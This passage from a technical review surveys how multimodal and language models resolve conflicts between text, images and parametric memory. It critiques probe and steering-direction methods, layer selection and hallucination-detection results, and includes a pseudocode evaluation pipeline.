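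Barua and colleagues do not claim that the models reason optimally. They fitted the weights to behavior and have no theory of why one model's weights differ from another's. Their length-normalized margins only approximate the log odds in the derivation. They varied the evidence extensively but never varied the prior on its own. For Qwen3.5, the prior counted only 0.53 to 0.66 times as much as Bayes' rule requires.

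The prior matters most when the rival source is the model's memory, because the prior then includes that memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* suggests that strength matters there too, at least under some prompts. Jeripity Venkata gave five models statements that contradicted 450 facts and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact had appeared in training. When a model had first stated its own answer, the odds that it followed the statement fell by 31 to 40% with each unit increase in log page views. When a model saw the statement straight away, it nearly always followed it, and page views made little difference for four of the five models. Strength of memory could still matter in the second case, because a model that follows 98% of statements has hardly any room to show a difference in its choices, though its margins might show one.

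A weighted sum of the two inputs may describe a model's average behavior but not how it reaches each answer. A model choosing between "gray" and "blue" has to pick one, however smoothly its margin moves. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a compromise was possible. Six vision-language models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from an image, which could be noisy, and a sentence giving a range. All six gave the image more weight when it was relatively more reliable, though they adjusted the weight less than an ideal observer would. But between 39 and 78% of their answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. An average image weight of 0.3 often meant that the model gave this midpoint on most trials and read the position from the image on the rest.

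That doesn't contradict the additive rule, since a model can shift probability gradually from one answer to another and still write only one of them. So "weighting the image at 0.7" describes the model's probabilities and doesn't necessarily describe how it arrives at any single answer. A model can also read a source well but combine it poorly with others. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, found that GPT-5 Mini had perfect accuracy on text but combined text and visual information inefficiently.

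### The balance point

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, a different group from the makers of MC2, separate preference from evidence in another way. They measure how uncertain the model is with each source alone, using the entropy of its prediction for the answer token:

H = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads out. From the text-only entropy H_t and the image-only entropy H_v they compute relative uncertainty:

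ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

This runs from −2 to 2, and a negative value means that the model is surer of the text.

To vary the relative uncertainty of the image and the text, the researchers drew colored shapes and wrote statements giving one shape a different color. They made the images harder by shrinking that shape and adding up to 70 others. They made the text harder by adding reasoning steps, so that "the square is blue" became a statement that the square has the same color as a morpho butterfly's wings. In all six models tested, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as the text became more uncertain relative to the image.

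The models differed in the value of ΔH at which that share crossed 50%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this value the balance point and treat it as the model's inherent preference. If it is below zero, the model has to be more certain about the text than the image to follow both equally often, so it favors images. The Qwen models they tested had negative balance points, while the LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero.

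The balance point can reverse a ranking based on counts. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but it was also better at reading these images, so the image was the easier source for more of its items. Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point, meaning it followed the image even when the text was considerably easier.

They also examined the intermediate layers by applying the model's final unembedding step to the hidden state after each one. On items within 0.5 of the balance point, the leading answer in LLaVA-1.6-7B switched between the text's answer and the image's answer an average of 1.43 times, compared with 0.71 times on clearer items. Zhang, Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model vacillating. Another possible explanation is that when two answers have nearly equal scores at every layer, small changes are enough to swap them, without any back-and-forth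 process. Under either explanation, the leading answer at one middle layer is least informative for closely balanced items.

### Two definitions of an inherent preference

The balance point and the ratio β_T/β_V are both meant to measure the preference that remains after accounting for the evidence, but the balance point can change even when the weights stay the same. Under the weighted rule with a prior of 0, a model is undecided when β_T e_T = −β_V e_V. If β_T/β_V is 0.6, that happens when the text evidence is 1.67 times as strong as the image evidence. We can convert this into a balance point by assuming that the two candidates are the only possible answers. With weak evidence, say e_T = 1.67 and e_V = −1, the entropies are 0.44 and 0.58, and the balance point is −0.28. With strong evidence, say e_T = 5 and e_V = −3, the entropies are 0.04 and 0.19, and the balance point is −1.30.

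A model with fixed weights would have a balance point that moves with the overall strength of the evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found such a shift when they split their items by total entropy, with balance points closer to zero in the more uncertain half. They also found that balance points varied significantly across datasets, including several MC2 tasks, and attributed this to differences in the data and to preferences specific to each kind of data. This variation makes it hard to regard the balance point as a single stable trait of a model.

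The ratio of weights looks steadier, since it barely changed with the kind of damage, but it does vary with the kind of image. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it goes from 1.06 on scanned documents to 1.45 on everyday photographs. The two measures can also give different results for the same model family. Qwen2.5-VL's balance point favors images, but Barua and colleagues found that the 3B version weights text somewhat more and the 7B version weights the two about equally. The groups used different images and texts, so the datasets may explain the difference. The weights seem the better measure where log probabilities are available, because they use the evidence for the two candidate answers, whereas entropy also rises when a model splits probability between "blue" and "Blue", which has nothing to do with either source.

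### What a probe would learn from the margin

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to predict the margin, or its sign, from hidden states. The margin will mostly be positive when the passage is clear and the photograph is blurry, and mostly negative when the passage is garbled and the photograph is sharp. A probe that detects only which source the model is more confident about would therefore do well, and "relative confidence" would be a more accurate label for its direction than "prefers text".

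Research on probes that predict something other than preference suggests how large such an effect can be. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on its next token. In GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's actual loss fell from 0.51 to 0.29 after controlling for the size of the hidden state and for output confidence, measured as the probability of the model's most likely token. Across 14 models, such controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation, with a range of 44 to 76%. The share removed could be quite different for source preference, but a probe's raw accuracy isn't enough to rule out confidence as an explanation.

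One remedy is to match the samples, keeping only text-following and image-following ones with similar values of e_T, e_V and π₀. If a probe trained on the matched samples drops to chance, the original probe probably relied on evidence strength or the prior. If it doesn't, something else separates the two groups, which could be a leaning toward a source or a surface feature. But discarding samples to match the groups can inflate accuracy. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict people's gender from brain scans without letting the classifier rely on overall brain size. Discarding people until brain size no longer differed between the groups made accuracy too high, because it tended to remove hard-to-classify cases.

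The other remedy is to regress out the evidence by predicting the margin from e_T, e_V and π₀, subtracting the prediction, and training the probe on what is left. Carmichael did the equivalent for output confidence. Snoek and colleagues instead removed brain size from the scan features, and found that doing this once on the whole dataset biased accuracy downward, sometimes significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they repeated the regression within each fold of the cross-validation. For preference probes, that means estimating the regression on the training items and applying it unchanged to the test items.

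In the weighted rule, β_T and β_V are constants for a given model and dataset, so they give a probe no differences between samples to learn from. If the rule were exactly right, regressing out the evidence and the prior would leave nothing to predict, even for a model with a strong preference. The rule accounts for roughly 70 to 86% of the variation in the margins, and the remainder includes measurement noise as well as any preference that varies from item to item. That remainder may be a larger share of the variation on clean inputs, where evidence strength varies less than it does in a grid of deliberately damaged inputs.

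Finding a direction for the preference itself therefore requires data in which the preference changes while the evidence stays the same. Changing the instructions is an obvious way to get such data, since telling InternVL3-14B to rely on the image or on the text strongly changed its choices on the same MC2 items. However, a direction found by comparing hidden states under the two instructions may also reflect the instructions' wording.

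Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, estimate their direction without using the conflict margin. They compare prompts that present a claim as definite with prompts that present it as an unverified rumor, using only claims that agree with the model's memory. Because these prompts contain no conflict, the direction cannot simply reflect which side won. But a rumor is weaker evidence than a definite statement, so the comparison isolates a claim's stated authority, which is one part of evidence strength. A model could be sensitive to stated authority without favoring passages over memory in general.

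## Turning hidden states into a preference direction

As the gray and blue example showed, the margin between two one-token answers is already linear in the normalized hidden state at the last layer. For a text answer a and an image answer b,

m = (u_a − u_b) · LN(h)

where u_a and u_b are the answers' unembedding vectors and h is the final hidden state. Many models, including the Llama and Qwen families, normalize by dividing h by the root mean square of its entries, r(h), and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. With these constants in a vector g, and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the margin becomes

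m = [g ⊙ (u_a − u_b)] · h / r(h)

Since r(h) is always positive, it cannot change the sign of the margin. A linear probe on the last layer could therefore predict the choice between these two answers perfectly, but the vector in brackets is different for each pair of answers.

A preference direction has to work for items with different answers. A simple model of the hidden states shows what that requires. Let s_i be +1 if the model follows the text on item i and −1 if it follows the image, and suppose that

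h_i = μ + s_i (d + a_i) + e_i

Here μ is an overall average, d is a part that all items share, a_i is a part specific to the item's two answers, and e_i is everything else. Subtracting the average hidden state of the image-following items from that of the text-following items gives

2d + (average a_i, text-following items) + (average a_i, image-following items)

plus any difference in e_i. If the text supports "gray" about as often as the image does, and likewise for other answers, the answer-specific parts cancel and 2d remains. That remainder is the preference direction, if there is one. Nothing about the model's architecture guarantees that d isn't zero.

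If the text's answer is always option A, every a_i is the same vector a, which separates "about to answer A" from "about to answer B". The subtraction then gives 2(d + a), which predicts text-following perfectly even if d is zero.

Researchers estimate d in four main ways. The methods hold different factors constant, so they differ in what the direction can encode besides preference.

### Contrasting two instructions

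One way to change the preference while keeping the item the same is to tell the model which source to use. Zhang and colleagues run each conflict sample twice, once with a request to answer from the vision context and once with a request to answer from the text context. They record the hidden state at the last prompt token and average the differences over N items:

d_ℓ = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i,ℓ [use the text] − h_i,ℓ [use the image])

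The output is one vector for each layer ℓ. The paper calls this step probing, although no classifier is trained. Both runs contain the same photograph, passage, question and options, so the item's topic and difficulty largely cancel out.

The wording of the instruction does not cancel, and the last hidden state may retain some information about the words "text" and "vision" whether or not the model acts on them. One could test for this by estimating the direction from one pair of instructions and trying it on another pair that shares no key words with the first, such as "trust what you read" and "trust what you see". The answer the model is about to give also changes when it obeys the instruction, but this effect should average out if the answers are varied enough.

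The method works only if the model follows the instructions it is given. Zhang and colleagues report that it fails on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which follows them too poorly to yield a meaningful direction. In the models where it worked, directions estimated from 25 samples steered about as well as those from 250, although the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B depended on which of MC2's tasks the samples came from. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) uses the method as a baseline on MC2 and three other conflict benchmarks.

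### Grouping samples by the model's choice

Instructions are unnecessary if the model already follows the text on some items and the image on others. Researchers can run ordinary conflict samples, sort them by the model's answer and subtract the averages:

d_ℓ = mean(h_ℓ | m > 0) − mean(h_ℓ | m < 0)

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their images were pictures of written passages, so both sources were documents. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) sorted conflicts between a passage and the model's memory in the same way. They then looked for differences in the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of subtracting the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large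 learned dictionary.

The prompts share a format and no instruction favors a source, but the two groups contain different items. Applied to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MC2, this method would put about 707 items in the text-following group, 172 of them about sentiment, and 1,043 in the image-following group, only 45 of them about sentiment. The direction would then point partly toward questions about people's feelings. Taking the difference within each of the eight tasks and averaging the results would remove this influence, but not differences among items in the same task, such as the strength of the evidence.

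Input order can cause a larger imbalance. In Lee, Yoon and Kim's main experiment on passages written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, among the samples where Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed one of the two documents, it followed the image in about 16% when the image came first and 87% when it came last. They fitted a separate direction for each order. If they had pooled the two orders, the image would have come first in about 87% of the text-following samples and 15% of the image-following ones.

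Swapping the option letters helps, but it doesn't always balance the groups. Suppose a model follows the text 90% of the time when the text's answer is option A and 50% of the time when it is option B. With equal numbers of both cases, 64% of the text-following answers are A, compared with 83% of the image-following answers. The direction therefore leans toward B, but only about a fifth as strongly as it would lean toward A if the text's answer were always A. MC2's consistency rule fixes this because each item it keeps contributes one A and one B to the same group, but it also drops weak preferences.

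### Comparing prompts with and without a passage

When the rival source is the model's memory, researchers can leave the passage out altogether. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compare a question such as "What is the capital of France?" with the same question after the statement that the capital is Lyon. With the sign arranged so that positive means context, their direction is

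d_ℓ = mean(h_ℓ | passage and question) − mean(h_ℓ | question alone)

They subtract in the opposite order, so their vector points toward memory. They keep an item only if the model answers the question and four paraphrases correctly without the passage, and gives the passage's answer when the prompt includes the passage.

In the retained items, only the question stays the same between runs. Adding the passage also lengthens the prompt, creates a conflict and changes the answer from "Paris" to "Lyon". The filter ensures that each run relied on the intended source, but it excludes every case in which the model was given the passage but did not follow it. Those cases would help distinguish following a passage from merely having one in the prompt.

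Lou and colleagues tested how much of the direction comes from having any passage in the input. They computed the same contrast with irrelevant passages and with passages supporting the model's own answer. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the conflict direction, it was 0.88 with the irrelevant-passage direction and 0.90 with the supporting-passage direction. Some of this similarity arises because all three contrasts subtract the same no-passage average. If the four averages were equally far from one another, the cosines would be 0.5. But a cosine of 0.88 means that about 77% of the conflict direction's squared length lies along the irrelevant-passage direction. The remainder may matter, since the conflict direction steered the models more strongly than either of the other two directions.

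One way to avoid the problem is to put a passage in every training prompt. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, did something similar for probes that detect whether a model treats a sentence as true. They trained one set of probes on sentences that all followed a premise and another set on sentences with no premise, so neither set could learn to use the presence of a premise to tell true sentences from false ones.

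### Training a probe on choices or probabilities

A supervised probe learns its weights from labeled hidden states. The simplest label is the model's choice, coded as 1 for text and 0 for image, but this ignores the size of the margin. A soft label keeps it. With two candidate answers, the label is the text answer's share of their combined probability,

y = 1/(1 + e^−m)

which is 0.52 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.99 for a margin of 5.

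Yan and colleagues use soft labels for three sources. At the last prompt token, they take the probabilities of the three option letters and match each letter to the source that supports it. They divide the hidden state by its length to get h̃, and their probe predicts

ŷ = softmax(W h̃ + b)

where W contains one weight vector for each source and b one constant for each. Training minimizes the soft cross-entropy, which penalizes the probe for giving a low probability to a source that the model favors:

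J = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_c y_i,c log ŷ_i,c

Here i runs over the n training samples and c over the sources. The output is three weight vectors per layer. Since softmax depends only on differences between scores, the direction that separates text from image is w_text − w_image.

The letter probabilities come from a softmax over the full vocabulary, so they need not add up to 1. Without rescaling, each sample's weight in the loss is proportional to the total probability of the three letters, so samples in which the model would probably have written something else have little influence. Rescaling gives every sample the same weight, including those in which the relative probabilities of the letters may mean little.

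Yan and colleagues built samples by combining text, image and audio from three of six categories, such as animals and vehicles, and used all 20 possible sets of three equally often. They trained on a pool with 1,000 samples for each source. Shuffling the options prevents the probe from using letters to identify sources, but the labels still come from the model's own choices. If a model follows images mainly when they show animals, the probe can learn to detect pictures of animals. Balancing the categories in the samples doesn't prevent this, because the imbalance comes from how the model answers.

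### Choosing the token

All four methods usually read the hidden state at the last prompt token, which can draw on the whole input. If every prompt ends with the same words, this token is the same in every sample. The model has not written anything yet, so the probe cannot read the answer from its output, although the late layers may already represent the next word.

Another option is to combine several tokens or read later ones. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) averages hidden states over all tokens that show the target behavior, such as following the image instead of prior knowledge. This suits long reasoning, where a model can switch between sources midway, but the averages then include words the model has written. Lou and colleagues generally got stronger control in both directions from the last token of the question than from the last token of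 the answer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that reading the last token separated the labels better than taking the maximum of each hidden-state entry over all tokens.

### Choosing the layer

Zhang and colleagues looked for layers where the two instructions produce a large difference in hidden states that varies little across samples, and chose layers 20 to 23. Large differences can be misleading if the norms of hidden states grow with depth, because the same relative difference is then larger in absolute terms in later layers.

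Lou and colleagues avoid this by using cosine similarity, which ignores length. At each layer, they compare the average hidden state with the passage to the average without it, and they choose the layer where the cosine is lowest. They exclude the final layer when the difference there reflects the word the model is about to produce. This rule selected layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B. It requires no search over steering results, but the layer where adding a passage changes the hidden state most may not be the layer where the model represents its choice of source most clearly.

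Selecting layers by predictive accuracy is closer to a probe's purpose. Yan and colleagues use the layer where their probe best predicts the preference. *REAL* (2025) ranks all 32 layers of Llama3-8B by AUROC to decide where to steer between context and memory. It keeps those above 88%, which are layers 5 and 11 to 16, a wider set than the layers 13 to 16 that Zhao and colleagues used.

Researchers have to choose the layer on different data from the data they report results on. Suppose a model has 32 layers and none of their probes does better than guessing. On 100 balanced test samples, each probe's accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard error of 5 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best probe would still score about 60%. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this inflation by fixing a layer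 in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth. A later sweep over ten depths found that the fixed layer's AUROC, averaged over their concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

### Normalization and scale

Hidden states differ greatly in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance within a group, per entry of the hidden state, was about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model, which gives standard deviations of roughly 0.1 and 63 to 84. A score of 5 along a direction, or a steering vector of length 5, therefore means something very different in the two models.

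The kind of normalization depends on the step. Yan and colleagues divide every hidden state by its own length, so the probe can use only its orientation. Schouten and colleagues subtract the overall average because their probes have no constant term, and the boundary would otherwise have to pass through the origin of the original space. Lee, Yoon and Kim rescale the finished direction to length 1, which makes scores and steering strengths easier to compare. For steering, Zhang and colleagues scale their direction to be as long as an average hidden state at that layer, so their default setting adds a vector about as large as the one already there.

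### Difference in means or logistic regression

A difference in means is the vector from the average of one group of hidden states to the average of the other. Logistic regression instead finds the weights that best sort individual samples into their groups. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference in means depends only on the two averages, while logistic regression uses every training sample.

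The difference in means and a trained classifier can give different directions. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. The first is 4 higher on average in text-following samples, but has a standard deviation of 4 within each group, perhaps because it mostly varies with the topic. The second is only 1 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in means is (4, 1), which gives most of the weight to the first entry. A classifier would separate the groups better by giving more weight to the second, because its difference is smaller but far more consistent.

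Sadeghi and Becker describe both as ends of one family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)^−1 Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ measures how the entries vary and covary within the groups, I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much the variation counts. A very large λ gives the difference in means. In the example, λ = 0 gives a direction proportional to (0.25, 4). If both groups are normally distributed and the two entries vary independently within each group, the difference in means has an AUROC of about 0.77 and the adjusted direction about 0.94. With enough data of this kind, logistic regression finds the adjusted direction.

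Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and researchers often have fewer samples than that. Σ then has no inverse, so λ has to be above zero. Logistic regression can also usually separate the training samples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its training accuracy means little.

The two methods often agree when the groups are well separated. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared their directions for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine similarity for compassion was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the groups overlapped most. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when the groups are hard to separate. That is reasonable for reading a preference, but for changing one, Sadeghi and Becker's results favor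 directions closer to the difference in means, at least for truthfulness and sentiment. Large classifier weights also don't necessarily mark the entries where the model represents the preference.

Pairing the samples helps logistic regression more than it helps a difference in means. Schouten and colleagues train their logistic regression on the difference between the hidden states for a statement and its negation, which cancels whatever the two share. The same approach would work for the two instructions. For a difference in means, the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the averages, so pairing helps only by putting the same items in both groups.

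### From conflict samples to a held-out score

The pipeline below applies to conflicts between text and an image. For conflicts between text and the model's memory, the parametric answer replaces the image's answer, and the variants that depend on a second input do not apply.

```
# 1. Split the underlying items before making variants
train, val, test = split(items, 70%, 15%, 15%)

# 2. Run the model on neutral conflict prompts
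for item in items:
    for v in variants(item):       # swap option order, input order,
                                   # and which source supports which answer
        for layer in layers:
            h[v, layer] = hidden state at the last prompt token
        m[v] = log P(text answer | v) - log P(image answer | v)

# 3. Fit a direction at each layer, using train only
for layer in layers:
    mu[layer] = mean of h[v, layer] over train
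    d = ONE of:
        mean(h with "use the text" - h with "use the image")
        mean(h where m > 0) - mean(h where m < 0)
        mean(h with passage - h without passage)     # text vs. memory
        weights that best predict 1/(1 + exp(-m)) from h - mu
    d[layer] = d / length(d)

# 4. Choose the layer, using val only
for layer in layers:
    z[v] = d[layer] . (h[v, layer] - mu[layer])      # v in val
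    quality[layer] = AUROC of z[v] for predicting m[v] > 0
best = layer with the highest quality

# 5. Score the held-out items once
for item in test:
    for v in variants(item):
        z[v] = d[best] . (h[v, best] - mu[best])
report AUROC of z[v] for predicting m[v] > 0
get error bars by resampling whole items, not variants
```

The split comes first because variants of one item have very similar hidden states. If the sky question with gray as option A is in the training set and the version with gray as option B is in the test set, a probe can do well by associating the sky question with the source that won in training. Lou and colleagues use a 70/15/15 split of a dataset with duplicate questions removed. In Lee, Yoon and Kim's data, each pair of passages appears twice, with the text and image roles exchanged, so both versions belong in the same subset. Different questions about one photograph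 also belong together. With eight variants each, 250 items make 2,000 samples but only 250 independent tests, so the error bars should come from resampling items.

Testing on neutral prompts also exposes some of the unwanted differences described above. None of these prompts contains the instructions, so a direction that encodes only the instructions' wording has nothing to detect. In a test of text against memory, every prompt contains a passage, so a direction that encodes only the presence of a passage gives all of them roughly the same score.

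Comparing scores across versions of a single held-out item can also show what a direction tracks. If the model follows the passage in every version of the sky question, a direction for source preference should give a positive score whether the passage says gray or blue, and whether that answer is option A or B. If the score changes sign when the passage and the photograph swap colors, the direction tracks the color in the answer, and if it changes sign when the options swap places, the direction tracks the letter.

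## What probes find from layer to layer

Fitting a direction at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. A rise in the curve can suggest that the model chooses its source in those layers, as Yan and colleagues concluded for models that take text, images and audio.

### A choice among three sources

Each conflict sample combines a sentence, an image and an audio clip about three different things. The sentence might describe a squawking bird while the image shows a bus and the audio is of a piano. The model has to choose what the example is mainly about from three options, each matching one source.

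Of the ten models tested on 1,000 samples, eight chose the image more than half the time, with a high of 82% for Gemini 3 Flash. The other two, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text 52% of the time. No model chose the audio in more than 21% of samples. These preferences depend on the other inputs in the prompt. With only text and an image, all ten models chose the image more often, including the two that had narrowly favored text. Ming-Lite-Omni chose the audio only 1% of the time, yet adding an audio clip changed which of the other two sources it favored.

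The researchers trained their soft-label probes on 80% of each model's balanced pool of 3,000 samples and tested them on 300. In the first 30% of layers, accuracy was between about 0.30 and 0.55. It rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the network, from about 0.50 to 0.90 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 0.50 to 0.80 in MiniCPM-o 2.6. In the last 20% of layers, it fell by 12 points in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B but only 3 in Ming-Lite-Omni. Accuracy tended to rise earlier and fall less in the larger models.

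With three equally common classes, chance is 0.33, and the standard error on 300 test samples is about 0.03. An early-layer accuracy of 0.55 is therefore far above chance, although Yan and colleagues describe the early accuracies as near chance. In some models, a linear probe can partly predict the choice from the early layers, perhaps using information about the subject matter.

They attribute the decline in the last layers to the model compressing its representations into an output. The shuffled options suggest a more specific explanation. By the end, the model only needs to produce a letter, which doesn't identify the source unless one knows which source each option went with. The decline therefore doesn't mean the preference weakens.

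However, if Ming-Lite-Omni follows the audio in 1% of ordinary conflicts, balancing the pool with 1,000 audio-following samples takes about 100,000 conflicts. Those samples are likely to be unusual, perhaps with a very distinctive sound or an unclear image. A probe could do well by recognizing these differences in the strength of the evidence.

### Using the probes to detect hallucinations

The researchers tested their hallucination detector on POPE and two other benchmarks, none of which had played a part in the training. For each benchmark, they decided which source the model should rely on and which might mislead it. POPE asks whether an object is in a photograph, so the photograph is the proper source and the text is the misleading one. The hallucination score is the probability that the probe assigns to the misleading source. The results on POPE were:

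| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC from guessing | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

AUPRC averages a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, over all levels of sensitivity. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the hallucination rate, so hallucinations occurred in 2 to 8% of these items. F1 combines precision with the share of hallucinations caught. An F1 of 0.54 could mean that the detector catches 54% of hallucinations and 46% of its alarms are false. The same detector's AUROC of 0.96 makes it seem much more reliable. On the other two benchmarks, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.89.

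The baselines, random guessing and a probe on layer 1, are easy to beat, since by layer 1 the last token has had little chance to gather information from the rest of the prompt. Yan and colleagues did not compare their detector with the model's own answer probabilities. They scored only items whose correct answer is "no", so every "yes" was a hallucination. If the model always picks its most probable answer, it says "yes" exactly when "yes" is more probable than "no", so comparing the two probabilities would identify every hallucination in this test, for an AUROC of 1.0. Any direction that tracks a leaning toward "yes" would also do well, even if it had nothing to do with sources.

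The probe may still be detecting reliance on text. But the question "Is there a dog in the photograph?" mentions a dog, so this test might not distinguish following the text from leaning toward "yes". A harder test would include photographs that do contain the object and measure how well the probe separates correct "yes" answers from false ones. Detecting a general leaning toward "yes" would help much less with that.

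One of the paper's headings states that modality preference "causes" hallucination, but the evidence under it is correlational. The probe gave the misleading source a higher probability when the model hallucinated, with a p-value of about 10^−60 on POPE. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't show what caused it. An unclear photograph, for example, could both raise the probe's score and lead the model to hallucinate.

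### Detecting a conflict and resolving it

A model's hidden states can reflect that two sources disagree without reflecting which one the model will follow. In the sky question, the passage and the photograph conflict regardless of whether the model answers "gray" or "blue". A probe for conflict detection separates conflicting inputs from consistent ones. A probe for resolution uses only conflicting inputs and separates those where the model follows one source from those where it follows the other.

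Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, built a simple dataset for studying conflict detection. Each of its 5,600 conflict samples pairs an image of a colored shape with a caption that gives the wrong color, such as a blue circle captioned "an image of a red circle". They trained probes on LLaVA-OneVision-7B to distinguish these samples from consistent ones. The test colors never appeared in training, so memorizing particular colors could not help. Some of the consistent captions named the correct color, and others named a second color but applied it to a different shape. The probe therefore could not succeed just by noticing a color word or counting the colors.

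The probes were highly accurate from layer 10 of the model's 28 layers onward. When the conflict signal was strong, the model's responses still ranged from firmly following the text to firmly following the image, with many undecided cases in between. The signal was weaker and more variable when the model was very confident in either answer. This may be because the model sometimes barely processes one of the sources, which would reduce both the conflict and the model's uncertainty.

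Nguyen and colleagues studied resolution by measuring how much the last token attended to the color word in the caption, rather than by training a probe. The difference in attention between conflicting and consistent inputs peaked in earlier layers than the difference between text-following and image-following answers. Both differences appeared mainly after layer 15. This is some evidence that the model detects conflicts before it resolves them, although attention weights alone don't show what the model does with the information.

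*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* looks for conflicts as a model writes out its reasoning. The researchers collected more than 7,500 reasoning chains from three models, using inputs that each contained one type of conflict, either between image and text, image and memory, or text and memory. Another language model marked the stretches where the reasoning relied on incompatible facts, and probes then classified every token as one of the three types or as no conflict. The probes worked best in layers 15 to 22 of the two 7B models, and up to about layer 39 of an 11B model.

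The linear probes' AUROC was 93.2 to 98.8% when the researchers took the highest score in each marked stretch, but 81.7 to 96.9% for single tokens. In one breakdown of the token-level results, the probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Conflict tokens make up only about 6% of these chains, so nearly four out of five flagged tokens would be false positives.

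The near-perfect recognition of conflicts between text and memory could also reflect the kind of task rather than the conflict itself, because those items, unlike the other two types, don't rely on visual evidence. The probes detect conflict and its type, but none of the labels indicates which source the model followed. The layers where the probes perform best therefore don't show where the model represents a preference.

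### Conflicts within text

Two years earlier, in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) had trained probes both to detect conflicts and to predict how the model would resolve them. They gave Llama3-8B questions with passages that either agreed with its answer from memory or contradicted it. A probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of passage was near chance in the early layers, began to improve around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% accuracy at layer 14. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would answer from a contradictory passage or from memory, improved until about layer 16. The follow-up paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, found a similar mid-layer conflict signal in Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B.

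Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model selects which source to use after it detects the conflict. The two-layer gap between the probes' peaks only weakly supports this, because probes can also peak later on harder tasks. The detection probe may also have been responding to the passages' wording, since the study's main dataset uses the name-swapping method of Longpre and colleagues, which can leave odd wording. Testing the probe on swapped passages about facts the model has never learned would help check this, because those passages have the same odd wording but don't contradict anything in the model's memory.

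In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write Python code, then told them that a function or operator in their code no longer existed. They also used simpler questions about capital cities and Olympic winners. They describe their probe as detecting whether a response relies on memory or on the prompt, but the data they list consist of conflicting and true statements, so the probe seems to detect conflicts. The 8B model followed its memory in 99% of the basic capital-city conflicts, which would have left very few examples of it following the prompt.

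For the 8B model, probe accuracy on the simpler questions rose from 66% at the first layer to 99% at the last. About 67% of the statements were conflicting, so always guessing "conflict" would have matched the first layer's result. On code, accuracy reached 96% by layer 3 and 100% by layer 12. This early rise may come from the wording of the deprecation notice. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a similar case, where a probe separated two tasks at every layer of Chameleon-7B, apparently by words such as "True" and "or" in the prompts. When accuracy is near 100% at every layer, comparing layers can't show where in the model a process takes place.

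A better test is whether a probe trained on the simpler questions works on code. For the 8B model, accuracy was close to 50% at most layers but reached 80.65% at layer 20. For the 3B model, it fell to 28% at one layer, so the probe was usually wrong there. Many of the other results were exactly 50.00%, which is what a probe scores on balanced data if it gives every sample the same label. Such a probe may still rank the samples correctly but have its cutoff in the wrong place, so AUROC would have been a better measure of transfer.

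Bae and colleagues also steered the models using the probes' directions. With the probe trained on the simpler questions, steering switched the source of the 8B model's code in 12.6% of attempts. The abstract presents 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but in the results section it is the raw success rate.

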